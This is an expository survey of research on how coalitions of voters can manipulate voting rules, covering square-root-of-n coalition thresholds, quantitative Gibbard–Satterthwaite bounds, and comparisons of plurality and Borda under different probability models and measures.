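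Baharad and Neeman (2002), in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, introduced the term "asymptotically strategy-proof" for a rule where the proportion of profiles that a coalition of fixed size can manipulate tends to zero as the number of voters, n, grows. For scoring rules, which include plurality and Borda, they found that this proportion falls at least as fast as 1/√n.

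That definition keeps the coalition's size fixed as the electorate grows. Ten voters can manipulate about 1.5% of plurality elections with a million voters, but only 0.15% of those with 100 million. A coalition that grows like √n keeps the same chance of success, although its share of the electorate shrinks like 1/√n. If the coalition grows like n^0.6, its share still tends to zero, but its chance of success tends to one. Plurality is therefore asymptotically strategy-proof under Impartial Culture, even though a vanishing fraction of the voters can manipulate it.

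Slinko's *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* gives a short counting argument for why √n appears for so many rules. It covers scoring rules in which every position on the ballot earns a different number of points. Let w be the number of points for first place, with 0 points for last.

- If k voters change their ballots, no candidate's score changes by more than kw. They can change the winner only if two candidates' scores differ by at most 2kw.
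- Under Impartial Culture, the probability that two candidates' scores differ by any one particular amount is at most a constant times 1/√n.
- There are 4kw + 1 whole numbers from −2kw to 2kw. Adding up their probabilities, and allowing for every pair of candidates, gives at most a constant times k/√n.

The constant depends on the rule and the number of candidates but not on k or n. Plurality gives second and third place the same points, so this version of the proof does not cover it. However, Slinko had already shown that the probability for a single voter under plurality is of exactly the order 1/√n.

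The argument bounds the chance of swaying an election, and so also the chance of manipulating it, since a coalition can't gain without changing the winner.

Baharad and Neeman's result doesn't require voters to be fully independent. Neighbours can influence each other, as long as the influence dies out quickly with distance and each voter, taken alone, is still equally likely to hold any ranking. But the voting rule must respond to votes in a reasonably steady way. Baharad and Neeman describe a three-candidate rule that doesn't. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise elects A if an even number of voters rank A first and B if the number is odd. About 8.8% of large elections under Impartial Culture have no Condorcet winner, and in all of those a single voter can manipulate the result by changing whether the number is odd or even, so adding voters doesn't make the rule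 safe.

### What happens around √n

Computer scientists usually set the problem up differently. They take a fixed group of voters who will vote as a block for a chosen candidate, and ask whether the group can make that candidate win given everyone else's ballots. They ignore the members' own rankings, so the question is whether the group can sway the election, not whether its members would gain from doing so.

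Procaccia and Rosenschein, in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved that under scoring rules a group that grows more slowly than √n almost never has any influence in a large election. This result assumes little more than that the other voters vote independently and are not too predictable. For groups that grow faster than √n but more slowly than n, they also assume that the other voters all draw their ballots from the same distribution. If two or more candidates then tie for the highest expected score, the group can almost surely elect whichever of them it likes. Under Impartial Culture, all the candidates have the same expected score, so the group can almost surely elect any candidate.

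Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended this in 2008 to *generalized scoring rules*, in which the winner depends only on which of a fixed list of weighted vote counts are positive, negative or zero. Nearly all common rules qualify, including instant-runoff, Copeland and maximin. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) summarises their result for coalitions larger than about √n. If all rankings are equally likely and the coalition has n^p members, with p between 1/2 and 1, the probability that it can't elect the candidate of its choice falls exponentially in n^(2p−1).

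That still isn't the power to force a result, because it depends on the other voters having split almost evenly.

Most members of such a group would not want to use their power either. If 1,000 voters chosen at random from the million in the example all voted for the runner-up, that candidate would gain about 667 votes and the winner would lose about 333, which is enough to change the result in 89% of elections. But only a sixth of the group, about 167 people, rank the third candidate first and the runner-up second. They are the only members who both could help the runner-up and would want to. By themselves they could manipulate about 23% of elections.

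These results left open what happens when the group's size is c√n for some constant c. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2018), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, showed that there is no sudden jump. Their assumptions are that

- the number of candidates is fixed;
- the rule treats all voters alike;
- voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, which gives every ranking at least some fixed positive probability;
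- every candidate's chance of winning stays above some fixed positive number as n grows.

For generalized scoring rules, the limiting probability that a group of c√n voters can change the result is then a smooth function of c. It is strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive c, and tends to 0 as c shrinks and to 1 as c grows. The same is true of the probability that the group can elect any candidate it likes. Both results hold whether the group is fixed in advance or consists of the best-placed voters. Without the restriction to generalized scoring rules, the probability need not tend to 0 as c shrinks. Baharad and Neeman's odd-or-even rule, for example, meets all four assumptions, yet even one voter has power in 8.8% of elections.

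Walsh had already seen the smooth curve in simulations of the veto rule with three candidates. With n ordinary voters and a coalition of k more, all with randomly weighted ballots, the coalition could elect its chosen candidate with a probability close to

1 − (2/3)e^(−k/√n).

This starts at 1/3, because that candidate wins a third of the time without any help, and reaches about 75% when k = √n.

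Mossel and colleagues give an explicit upper bound on the number of voters needed under any rule that meets their four assumptions, but the bound is very loose. For three candidates under Impartial Culture and a 95% chance of being able to elect any candidate, the formula gives c of about 460. That is about 460,000 voters in an electorate of a million, whereas a couple of thousand would be plenty under plurality. The theorem establishes the √n scale but isn't useful for estimating the numbers in an actual election.

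Xia later settled the rate for coalitions of every size. Under Impartial Culture and a range of related models, the probability that some coalition of at most k voters can manipulate the election is of order

min(k/√n, 1)

for many common rules, including Borda and instant-runoff. "Of order" means that the true probability lies between two constant multiples of this expression. Each extra member therefore adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success until the coalition reaches the scale of √n. The table for plurality follows this pattern: one voter can manipulate 0.15% of elections, ten can manipulate 1.5%, and the proportion starts to level off in the hundreds.

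The same rate holds for the chance that k voters can change the winner, whether or not they benefit from the change. Under Impartial Culture, requiring them to benefit changes the constant but not the scale, because so many voters hold each possible ranking that there are easily enough who want the change to form a coalition.

Electing the candidate who would have come last is much harder, because the coalition has to close several gaps at once. Xia shows that, for scoring rules other than veto, with n voters and m candidates, a coalition of size k below √n can do this with probability of order (k/√n)^(m−1). With three candidates, halving the size of a small coalition cuts its chance to about a quarter.

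### How rare can manipulable profiles be?

Under plurality, a single voter's chance of being able to manipulate falls only like 1/√n. A better-designed rule might make that chance much smaller. If manipulable profiles were rare enough under such a rule, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would still hold but would have little practical importance.

A rule that is almost a dictatorship can achieve this, so the quantitative versions of the theorem apply only to rules that are ε-far from the non-manipulable ones. Plurality with three candidates is about 1/3-far, where distance is again the share of profiles on which the winner would have to change. Limiting it to two possible winners would change the winner on about a third of profiles, those where the excluded candidate wins, and turning it into a dictatorship would change the winner on about two thirds.

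Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, proved the first general result. They considered a random profile, a random voter and a random new ballot for that voter. If the rule has three candidates and is at least ε away from both dictatorships and rules with only two possible winners, the new ballot gives the voter a better result with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where C is a positive constant that the authors describe as extremely low. If the rule is also neutral, meaning it treats all candidates alike, the bound improves to C′ε²/n, with a more reasonable constant.

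Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, dealt with neutral rules for m ≥ 4 candidates. If such a rule is ε-far from every dictatorship, the proportion of profiles that a single voter can manipulate is at least

ε² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰).

Mossel and Rácz then removed the requirement of neutrality, which many ordinary rules violate when they break ties. For any rule with m ≥ 3 candidates that is ε-far from the non-manipulable rules, the proportion is at least

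ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶).

For plurality with three candidates and a million voters, this lower bound is about 10⁻⁵²⁷, while the true figure is 0.0015. Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best exponents and doubt that their method could produce them.

The bound matters because it shrinks polynomially, like a fixed power of n and m, and not exponentially, like 2⁻ⁿ. Interest in this distinction comes from a 1989 proposal by John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick that a rule might be safe in practice if finding a successful lie took too much computation. Bartholdi and James Orlin later showed that manipulating instant-runoff is NP-hard when there are many candidates, so probably no fast method works in every case.

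But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so most cases may still be easy. If a random change to a random voter's ballot succeeds with probability 1/p, where p is a polynomial in n and m, then a computer can find a success in about p random attempts, which takes polynomial time, at least in theory. If successes were exponentially rare, random search would be impractical even for quite small elections. Mossel and Rácz show that each attempt need only shuffle four neighbouring candidates on one voter's ballot. Computational difficulty therefore can't hide every manipulation if the rule is far from the non-manipulable ones.

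It could still protect most elections from most voters. Friedgut and colleagues point out that only a small minority of voters might be able to lie successfully, while everyone else has no successful lie or can't find one. But with only three candidates, a successful lie is easy to find if one exists, because a voter has five alternative ballots and can try them all.

All these theorems also assume Impartial Culture, under which every profile is equally likely. Some assumption about the distribution of votes is unavoidable, because for any rule one can choose a distribution that never produces a manipulable profile.

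### When opinion leans

The square-root coalition size no longer holds after a small change to Impartial Culture. One alternative, *Impartial Anonymous Culture*, treats every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings as equally likely. With three candidates, an even split among the six rankings is then no more likely than a split in which 90% of voters share the same ranking.

Baharad and Neeman describe an equivalent procedure with an urn that starts with one ball for each ranking. Each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking, and returns the ball along with another of the same kind. The early draws affect all the later ones, so a large electorate ends up leaning toward some rankings. Under Impartial Culture, voters return only the ball they drew, and no such lean develops.

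Slinko proved in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* that under this model, the probability that k out of n voters can change the result is at most a constant times k/n, for scoring rules and for rules that eliminate candidates by their scores. For plurality with three candidates, the probability is about 3k/n when k is small. With a million voters, some coalition of 1,000 can manipulate the result in about 0.3% of elections, compared with 89% under Impartial Culture. A coalition must therefore grow in proportion to the electorate to keep the same chance of success.

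Even with no limit on size, coalitions can manipulate only 7/24 (about 29%) of large three-candidate plurality elections under this model. Under Impartial Culture, the proportion tends to 100% as the number of voters grows.

Perturbed Culture makes the lean explicit. As before, let c be the candidate at the top of the favoured ranking, which each voter adopts with probability θ. In a large electorate, c's share of first places is close to

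θ + (1 − θ)/m.

Suppose a coalition wants to elect another candidate, d. Everyone who adopts the favoured ranking prefers c, and so do half of the voters who draw at random. The voters who prefer d to c are the other half, whose share is

(1 − θ)/2.

The best they can do is all vote for d. They succeed if (1 − θ)/2 is greater than θ + (1 − θ)/m. Multiplying both sides by 2m gives

m(1 − θ) > 2mθ + 2(1 − θ),

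which simplifies to

θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

Durand proves that this threshold is sharp, like the one for plurality with runoff. The threshold is 1/7 for three candidates and 1/5 for four, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of candidates increases. Under instant-runoff, it is zero. In Durand's simulations with four candidates and up to 256 voters, the probability that some coalition can manipulate the election falls gradually as θ rises, and more steeply when there are more voters. Exactly at the threshold, the probability seems to settle at a value below 1, though nobody has proved this.

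The threshold determines whether a coalition can succeed, but not how large it has to be. If m = 4 and θ = 0.1, for example, θ is below 1/5, so plurality is almost always manipulable in a large electorate. The favourite gets 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 32.5% of first places and each rival gets 22.5%. For a rival d, another 22.5% of the voters rank d above the favourite but put someone else first. Only these voters can help d, and they have to make up a gap of 10 percentage points. A successful coalition therefore needs about 10% of the electorate, or 100,000 voters out of a million.

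A coalition of √n voters, here 1,000 people, has almost no chance of changing the result. The favourite's lead over d averages 100,000 votes with a standard deviation of about 735, so it would have to fall more than 130 standard deviations below its average to shrink to 1,000.

The same calculation works for any θ between zero and the threshold. The smallest successful coalition has about θn members, which is the favourite's expected lead.

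Plurality can therefore be manipulable in nearly every election without being vulnerable to small groups. With four candidates, some coalition can almost always manipulate a large election under both Impartial Culture and Perturbed Culture with θ = 0.1. In an electorate of a million, that coalition needs a few hundred voters under Impartial Culture but 100,000 under Perturbed Culture.

A very small lean is enough to produce this difference. With four candidates, a million voters and θ = 0.01, the favourite expects 25.75% of first places and each rival 24.75%. Even in a race this close, the expected lead of 10,000 votes is 14 standard deviations, so a coalition of 1,000 has practically no chance of changing the result. For √n voters to matter, θ has to be of order 1/√n, which in this electorate means a lead of about a tenth of a percentage point.

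Procaccia and Rosenschein's theorem generalizes this to scoring rules. If a single candidate has the highest expected score and voters draw their ballots independently from the same distribution, a coalition that grows more slowly than n almost surely can't change the result. Coalitions of about √n voters matter only when two or more candidates tie exactly for the highest expected score, though other candidates can have lower expected scores. For example, if the expected shares of a million votes are 45% each for A and B and 10% for C, the gap between A and B averages about 760 votes. C's supporters can easily close it if enough of them prefer the runner-up.

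Impartial Culture always assumes this exact tie. Many researchers have criticised the model as unrealistic, and most who use it aren't trying to predict elections. Pritchard and Wilson chose it because it concentrates on close elections, where manipulation is easiest, although they warn that the manipulable elections in a more realistic model might look different. Mossel and colleagues use such models to test claims that manipulation is usually hard to compute. If manipulation is easy to compute under a simple model, anyone who claims that it is generally hard has to explain why that model doesn't count.

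The prediction that 1,000 voters in a million can usually manipulate a plurality election holds only if real electorates are balanced to within a tenth of a percentage point, which neither purpose requires. Real elections are sometimes that close, but in most of them one candidate has a lead that grows with the size of the electorate, and we don't know beforehand how large that lead will be. The chance that a small coalition will be large enough to manipulate the result is then closer to a multiple of k/n than of k/√n.

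## Plurality and Borda compared: the ranking depends on the measure

Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules. With three candidates, any scoring rule can be written as (1, λ, 0), where first place earns one point, second place earns λ points (between 0 and 1) and last place earns none. Plurality has λ = 0 and Borda has λ = 1/2. When λ = 1, the rule is anti-plurality, also called Veto, and the candidate with the fewest last places wins.

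Researchers disagree about whether plurality or Borda is harder to manipulate. The answer depends on whether the voters who change their ballots must benefit, which elections are considered likely, and whether the coalition's size is limited.

### Three rules on one set of ballots

Suppose 21 voters rank three candidates:

- 9 voters rank B, A, C.
- 8 voters rank A, B, C.
- 4 voters rank C, A, B.

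Under Borda, with the usual 2, 1 and 0 points, A wins with 29 points to B's 26 and C's 8. If four of B's supporters submit B, C, A, ranking A last instead of second, A falls to 25 points, C rises to 12, and B wins with 26.

The other two rules are also manipulable here, but with coalitions of different sizes.

| Rule | Honest winner | Fewest voters who can change the winner and gain | Fewest ballots that can change the winner |
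|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B, by 9 votes to 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda | A, by 29 points to 26 | 4 | 2 |
| Anti-plurality | A, with no last places to B's 4 | 5 | 3 |

Under plurality, two of C's supporters can elect A by voting for A, while under anti-plurality, five of B's supporters have to rank A last. Both numbers are for an outright win, not a tie.

Suppose A leads B under the rule (1, λ, 0). Two kinds of voter who prefer B to A can help B by changing their ballots. A voter who ranks B, A, C can move A to last place, which narrows the gap by λ. A voter who ranks C, B, A can move B to first place, which narrows it by 1 − λ. Only the second method works under plurality, and only the first works under anti-plurality. Both work under Borda, but each narrows the gap by only half a point.

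Ranking a rival last can also backfire, because it helps the third candidate. In *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson give a Borda election in which two voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, A, C, two rank B, C, A and three rank C, A, B. B wins with 10 points, against 9 for A and 8 for C. If both A-B-C voters rank B last, C, the candidate they like least, wins with 10 points. The C-A-B voters can improve their result by putting A first. If one of them does so, A ties with B, and if two do, A wins.

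### Do the voters have to gain?

We can't rank the rules from one set of ballots, so we need to know how often each rule is vulnerable. The table assumes a million voters under Impartial Anonymous Culture, where every split among the six rankings is equally likely. It gives the approximate chance that some coalition of 1,000 voters can change the winner, calculated from how often the top two candidates are nearly tied.

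| | Plurality | Borda | Anti-plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voters need not gain | 0.61% | 0.83% | 0.89% |
| Every voter must gain | 0.31% | 0.21% | 0.44% |

Plurality is the safest rule in the first row and Borda in the second, although both rows have the same electorate and coalition size.

If voters need not benefit from changing their ballots, one ballot can close the gap between the leader and the runner-up by up to two points under all three rules. This happens when the voter moves the leader from first to last and the runner-up from last to first, although under plurality it is enough to switch the vote from the leader to the runner-up. The safest rule is therefore the one with the fewest close results. Close results are more common under Borda than under plurality because Borda's points for second place draw the candidates' scores together. They are more common still under anti-plurality,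 where the top two candidates are those with the smallest shares of last-place votes, because the two smallest of three shares tend to be closer together than the two largest.

If every voter in the coalition has to gain, the best-placed voter can close the gap by a full point under plurality or anti-plurality but by only half a point under Borda. This difference outweighs the effect of Borda's closer results, so Borda is harder to manipulate. In a large electorate of n voters, the chance that a single voter can manipulate the result is 25/(12n) under Borda, which Slinko credits to Favardin, Lepelley and Serais, and about 3/n under plurality.

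The ε-manipulability of Hechler and colleagues belongs with the first row because it doesn't require anyone to gain. Changing the share of each ballot type by at most ε can close the gap by up to 4ε, whatever λ is, so for small ε this measure also depends only on how often results are close. In their simulations, ε-manipulability rose steadily as λ went from 0 to 1, so plurality was the least manipulable, anti-plurality the most, and Borda in between.

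Three methods led to this result. The first estimated the volume of the boundary between two candidates' winning regions by picking random points in a four-dimensional box. The second generated 10,000 elections for each value of λ and tried 125 random changes to each election, with ε = 0.1. The third replaced the random changes with 30 fixed ones, each of which moved a share ε from one ballot type to another.

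The ranking is plausible, but the numbers are less reliable. Testing random changes can miss one that would have worked. The 30 fixed changes also miss some ε-manipulable elections, because they close the gap by at most 2ε, half of what the definition allows. Setting ε = 0.1 is generous, since it lets up to 30% of the electorate change its vote. The volume calculation also departs from Impartial Culture.

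The students also tested elimination versions of these rules, which remove the candidate with the lowest score and then count again. Setting λ = 0 gives instant-runoff, and λ = 1 gives Coombs. ε-manipulability was lowest near λ = 0.6, which they don't explain, but even there it was higher than under plurality. Durand, by contrast, found that coalitions could manipulate instant-runoff less often than plurality. A close elimination can make an election ε-manipulable even if none of the voters who could change the result would want to.

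Hechler and colleagues suspect that plurality has the lowest ε-manipulability of any three-candidate rule that treats all voters and all candidates equally, but nobody seems to have proved this.

### Saari's small groups

The mathematician Donald Saari made the best-known argument for Borda in *Susceptibility to manipulation* (1990). He distinguished *micro manipulation*, by a small fraction of the voters, from *macro manipulation*, by a large coordinated group. His results concern micro manipulation, and he suggests they hold for groups of up to about 5% of the electorate.

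Saari's measure is the proportion of three-candidate elections in which a small group succeeds in moving one candidate, B, above another, A. Saari assumes that all lists of ballot shares are equally likely and that the group is an equal mix of the two kinds of voter who can help, those who rank B, A, C and those who rank C, B, A. Saari concluded that Borda has the lowest proportion of any three-candidate scoring rule, and that plurality and anti-plurality are tied for the highest.

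The calculation behind this ranking appears to be wrong. Members of the first kind close the gap by λ each and members of the second kind by 1 − λ, so an equal mix closes it by half a point per member under every rule. Again, only the frequency of close results matters. Under Saari's assumptions, A and B are nearly tied about 11% more often under Borda than under plurality or anti-plurality, so Borda should come last on this measure. The published proof seems to leave out part of the region whose volume it needs. (The corrected figure for Borda also reproduces the 25/(12n) result above.)

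Saari's conclusion is still right for a coalition that can choose its members. Under plurality, such a coalition would recruit only C-B-A voters, each of whom closes the gap by a full point. In an equal mix, half the members are B-A-C voters, who already vote for B and can do nothing more. The measure assumes an equal mix, so it understates plurality's weakness against such a coalition. Under Borda, both kinds of voter are equally useful, so choosing between them doesn't help.

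With four candidates, the rule Saari finds best gives equal points to a voter's top two candidates and none to the others. This result relies on the same method, so it needs checking too.

### How large is the smallest coalition?

Another measure is the average size of the smallest coalition that can succeed. John Chamberlin estimated this by simulation in 1985 for four rules with three candidates, assuming Impartial Culture. With 1,000 voters, the average was 15.4 voters under Borda, 12.4 under plurality, 11.6 under Coombs and 5.9 under instant-runoff. With 21 voters, plurality and Borda were almost equal.

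Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, later calculated that with 1,000 voters the averages should be about 15.4 for plurality and 26.8 for Borda. They suggest that Chamberlin's figures are lower because he included only the roughly 30% of elections in which all four rules were manipulable. Those elections may be unusually easy to manipulate.

They also found a more serious problem with measuring rules by the average size of the smallest coalition. This average grows without limit as λ approaches 1, so rules look better the closer they are to anti-plurality. At λ = 1, however, the average is small again.

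Suppose λ = 0.99 and A leads B, with C third. B's supporters can close the gap by ranking A last, but each one who does gives C almost a full point, so C may win if it was close behind B. To prevent this, the coalition must also recruit C-B-A voters to put B first. Each of them raises B's score by only 0.01 and lowers C's by the same amount, so the coalition may need thousands of them. With a million voters, the average is about 7,900.

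At λ = 1, moving B from second place to first has no effect, so the elections where manipulation took thousands of voters can no longer be manipulated and drop out of the average. In the remaining half, the smallest successful coalition averages only about 260 voters. The average is therefore highest for rules under which manipulation is often very difficult but still possible.

Pritchard and Slinko propose the *threshold coalition size* instead. This is the gap between the top two candidates divided by the most that one willing voter can close it. For three candidates,

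threshold size = (winner's score − runner-up's score) / max(λ, 1 − λ).

The threshold ignores the risk that the third candidate will overtake both, so it is a lower limit on the size of a successful coalition. For plurality and Borda in large electorates, it practically equals the size of the smallest successful coalition. With a million voters, the average gap is about 488 points under plurality and 423 under Borda. But each voter can close the gap by only half a point under Borda, compared with one point under plurality, so the average threshold is 846 voters under Borda and 488 under plurality.

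On this measure, Borda is the best scoring rule for three or four candidates. With five or more, the best rule gives one point to each of a voter's top m/2 candidates (rounded down, where m is the number of candidates) and nothing to the rest. Its advantage over Borda is small at first. With five candidates and a million voters, the averages are 366 for this rule, 352 for Borda and 299 for plurality.

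An average doesn't show how much the coalition sizes vary. Pritchard and Wilson's formulas, which gave the earlier plurality figures, also cover the other two rules. The table again assumes Impartial Culture, three candidates and a million voters.

| Largest coalition allowed | Plurality | Borda | Anti-plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| 500 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 66% | 50% |
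| 2,000 | 99.8% | 93% | 50% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Borda is the safest rule against smaller coalitions, and anti-plurality is the safest against larger ones. Plurality is no safer than Borda at any limit on coalition size. With five or six candidates, the common scoring rules differ much less.

### Coalitions of any size

The last row of the table illustrates a theorem that Kim and Roush proved in 1996. Under Impartial Culture, the probability that some coalition, of whatever size, can manipulate the election tends to 1 for every scoring rule except anti-plurality. Pritchard and Slinko give a short argument for this. About a sixth of the voters in a three-candidate election rank the winner last and the runner-up second. If enough of them put the runner-up first, the runner-up wins, because it gains points while the winner gains none and the third candidate loses some. The number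 of these voters grows in proportion to n, while the gap they must close grows only like √n, so in a large electorate there are almost always enough of them.

Under anti-plurality, swapping first and second place has no effect, because both earn the same points. The runner-up's supporters can only help by ranking the winner last, and each one who does so gives the third candidate a point. With three candidates, this works only if the runner-up is closer in score to the winner than to the third candidate, which happens half the time.

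Kim and Roush's theorem doesn't distinguish plurality from Borda, since both end up at 100%. Impartial Anonymous Culture does, because one candidate often has a large lead under that model. With three candidates and no limit on the coalition's size, the probability of manipulation in a large electorate is

- 3/16, or about 19%, for Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the best record in head-to-head contests;
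- 7/24, or about 29%, for plurality;
- about 1/2 for Borda.

Slinko takes these limits from work by Lepelley and Mbih and by Favardin, Lepelley and Serais. Under the same model, Borda resisted manipulation by one voter or by 1,000 better than plurality did, but it does much worse when coalitions can be any size. Saari expected Borda to do badly against large coordinated groups, and Durand's thresholds under Perturbed Culture are consistent with this (1/4 for Borda with three candidates, compared with 1/7 for plurality).

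The earlier plurality example shows how Borda can be harder for small groups to manipulate and easier for large ones. A had 4,000 first-place votes, B had 3,500 and C had 2,500. Suppose each candidate's supporters split evenly over their second choice.

- **Plurality:** As before, B needs 501 of the C-B-A voters. If all 1,250 of them voted for B, they could overcome a lead of almost 1,250, which is 2.5 times the actual lead of 500.
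- **Borda:** With points of 1, 1/2 and 0, A leads by 375. Each helper closes the gap by half a point, so the coalition needs 751 members. But B can recruit from both the 1,250 C-B-A voters and the 1,750 B-A-C voters. Together they could close a gap of 1,500 points, four times the actual lead.

Under plurality, B depends on the third-placed candidate's supporters, the smallest of the three groups. Under Borda, B's own supporters can also help. As A's lead grows, plurality generally becomes safe before Borda does.

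Exact calculations by Reyhani and colleagues for 32 voters and three candidates show both effects. Under Impartial Anonymous Culture, a coalition can manipulate the result in 47% of elections under Borda but only 29% under plurality. But among the manipulable elections, the smallest coalition that can change the result averages 5.0 voters under Borda and 3.1 under plurality.

Reyhani and colleagues also consider an organiser who knows how many voters hold each ranking but not which voters hold it. The organiser interviews voters at random until those interviewed include a successful coalition. In manipulable elections, this takes an average of 13.7 interviews under Borda and 14.8 under plurality. Borda takes fewer interviews, even though it needs a larger coalition, because more of the voters are suitable recruits.

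The study compared seven rules on three measures: how often the rule is manipulable, the size of the smallest coalition and the number of interviews. It calculated each measure under both Impartial Culture and Impartial Anonymous Culture, and the six resulting rankings all differed. Copeland's rule was the least often manipulable under both models, but this partly reflects how the study handled ties. With three candidates, an odd number of voters and random tie-breaking, Copeland's rule is never manipulable.

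### The price of a lie

All these measures depend on a model of how people vote, except when applied to a single election. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* by counting how many extra copies of an honest ballot are needed, in the worst case, to match one voter's best lie. The fewer copies needed, the less a voter gains by lying instead of finding like-minded people to vote.

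Under Borda with m candidates, one lie can have the same effect as m − 2 extra honest ballots, however many voters there are. With three candidates, that is one ballot. In the 21-voter election, a B-A-C voter who ranks A last takes one point from A, which narrows A's lead over B by one point. An extra honest B-A-C ballot gives two points to B and one to A, which narrows the lead by the same amount.

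Under plurality, a voter may need extra honest ballots equal to about half the electorate to do as well as with one strategic vote. A voter who ranks C, A, B can help A by voting for A, but extra honest ballots would add votes only for C. If C is far behind, these ballots don't help until there are enough of them to elect C. Under instant-runoff, the number needed can be as high as n − 1 when there are at least four candidates.

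Under anti-plurality, B may never overtake A, however many honest B-A-C ballots are added. Each one gives both A and B a point, so the gap between them stays the same. A B-A-C voter can deny A that point by ranking A last.

Borda is the only well-known rule in the study whose price doesn't grow with the electorate, but other scoring rules share this property. Berker and colleagues prove an upper bound on the price that doesn't depend on the number of voters for any scoring rule in which each position earns fewer points than the one above. For the points (1, 1/4, 0), for example, the price is at most three ballots. However, no scoring rule has a lower price than Borda unless there are very many candidates compared with voters, in which case plurality's price can be lower.

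They also prove a more general limit. If a rule treats all voters alike, lets every candidate win in some election and has a price that stays below a fixed number however many voters there are, that number must be at least m − 2. Borda is therefore as good as any such rule.

This is a strong result, but it concerns a single voter in the least favourable election. It does not establish how often such elections occur or how Borda would fare against a large coalition.

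### The measures side by side

The table compares plurality and Borda with three candidates and a large electorate.

| Source | What the measure counts | Must the voters gain? | Which elections? | Safer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hechler and colleagues | Elections that change if each ballot type's share changes by at most ε | No | All lists of shares equally likely | Plurality |
| Saari | Elections in which a small, evenly mixed group can reverse two candidates | Yes | All lists of shares equally likely | Borda as published, plurality if recalculated |
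| Pritchard and Slinko | Average threshold coalition size | Yes | Impartial Culture | Borda |
| Pritchard and Wilson | Elections that a coalition of limited size can manipulate | Yes | Impartial Culture | Borda |
| Kim and Roush | Elections that a coalition of any size can manipulate | Yes | Impartial Culture | Neither |
| Slinko, citing earlier work | Elections that a coalition of any size can manipulate | Yes | Impartial Anonymous Culture | Plurality |
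| Berker and colleagues | Honest ballots needed to match one voter's best lie | Yes | The worst case | Borda |

Borda resists manipulation better than plurality when the coalition is small, can choose its members and its members must gain. Plurality does better when nobody has to gain, or when the coalition can be of any size and one candidate may have a large lead. Measures that limit the coalition's size and require its members to gain are the most relevant to the danger of a few voters overturning an election for their own benefit, and these measures favour Borda.

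### Is there a measure for every rule?

Saari claimed that the right measure and assumptions can make any scoring rule look the best. The simplest form of this claim is clearly true for plurality and anti-plurality. Suppose A and B are the only serious contenders. If nobody ranks C first, everyone already votes for their preferred contender under plurality, so no one can gain by lying. Anti-plurality is safe instead if nobody ranks C last, because everyone already puts their less preferred contender last.

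Saari's theorem goes further. It varies the mix of B-A-C and C-B-A voters in the small group and states that every three-candidate scoring rule is the best for some mix. This seems to fail once the calculation is corrected. If a fraction c of the group ranks B, A, C, the group closes the gap by an average of

cλ + (1 − c)(1 − λ)

per member. This changes at a constant rate as λ goes from 0 to 1, so it is always lowest at one end (or the same everywhere, if c = 1/2). Close results are also least common at the two ends. The best rule is therefore always plurality or anti-plurality, and no mix favours Borda or anything else in between.

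A different measure does what Saari wanted. Suppose the coalition has a limited budget and can recruit either one B-A-C voter or r C-B-A voters for the same cost. It will choose whichever option closes the gap more, so each unit of cost closes it by the larger of λ and r(1 − λ). The safest rule makes these equal, which gives

λ = r / (1 + r).

Differences in how often results are close are too small to change this. If both kinds of voter count equally, r = 1 and Borda is the safest rule. If two C-B-A voters count as much as one B-A-C voter, the safest rule has λ = 2/3. By choosing r, we can make any rule strictly between plurality and anti-plurality the safest, and those two extremes are the limits as r becomes very small or very large.

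Saari's general claim is therefore right, but only if we can choose assumptions that suit the rule. If we fix Impartial Culture, three candidates and the requirement that every coalition member gains, plurality is never safer than Borda, whatever limit we set on the coalition's size.

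## Coalitions that do not know how the others will vote

The small coalitions described so far knew exactly how everyone else would vote. Suppose instead that a coalition knows only the voting rule and its own members' preferences. Under most familiar rules, size then has the opposite effect, because a small coalition cannot tell whether any particular lie would help, but some coalitions with about half of the voters can.

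### Ruling candidates out

Once a coalition has chosen its ballots, the winner may still depend on the other voters. The *option set* of those ballots is the set of candidates who could win, depending on how the others vote. Under plurality with five voters, if a coalition of three all vote for B, their option set contains only B. If the coalition has only two voters and both vote for B, any candidate could still win.

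Arribillaga and colleagues compare the option set of the coalition's honest ballots with the option set of some dishonest ones. The dishonest ballots are an *obvious group manipulation* if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some candidate who could win under honest voting is worse, for every member, than every candidate who could win after the lie.
- Some candidate who could win after the lie is better, for every member, than every candidate who could win under honest voting.

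For a single voter, this is obvious manipulation, which Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill introduced in 2020 to separate lies that are easy to find from lies that require detailed information. Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura independently defined the same group version for markets in which people exchange houses, in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026).

Both conditions require a coalition powerful enough to rule out at least one candidate, whatever the other voters do. The first requires that the lie make it impossible for the bad candidate to win, and the second requires that honest ballots would have made it impossible for the good candidate to win.

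### A plurality election with five voters

Suppose five voters use plurality and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. Three of them form a coalition. Two rank B, C, A and the third ranks C, B, A. They know nothing about the other two voters, who could vote in any of these ways:

| The other two vote for | Winner if the coalition is honest | Winner if all three vote for B |
|---|---|---|
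| A and A | A, on the tie-break | B |
| A and B | B | B |
| A and C | B, on the tie-break | B |
| B and B | B | B |
| B and C | B | B |
| C and C | C | B |

Any of the three candidates could win if the coalition's members vote honestly, but only B can win if they all vote for B. Every member prefers B to A, so the first condition holds. The members can therefore rule out the candidate they all like least without polling the other voters.

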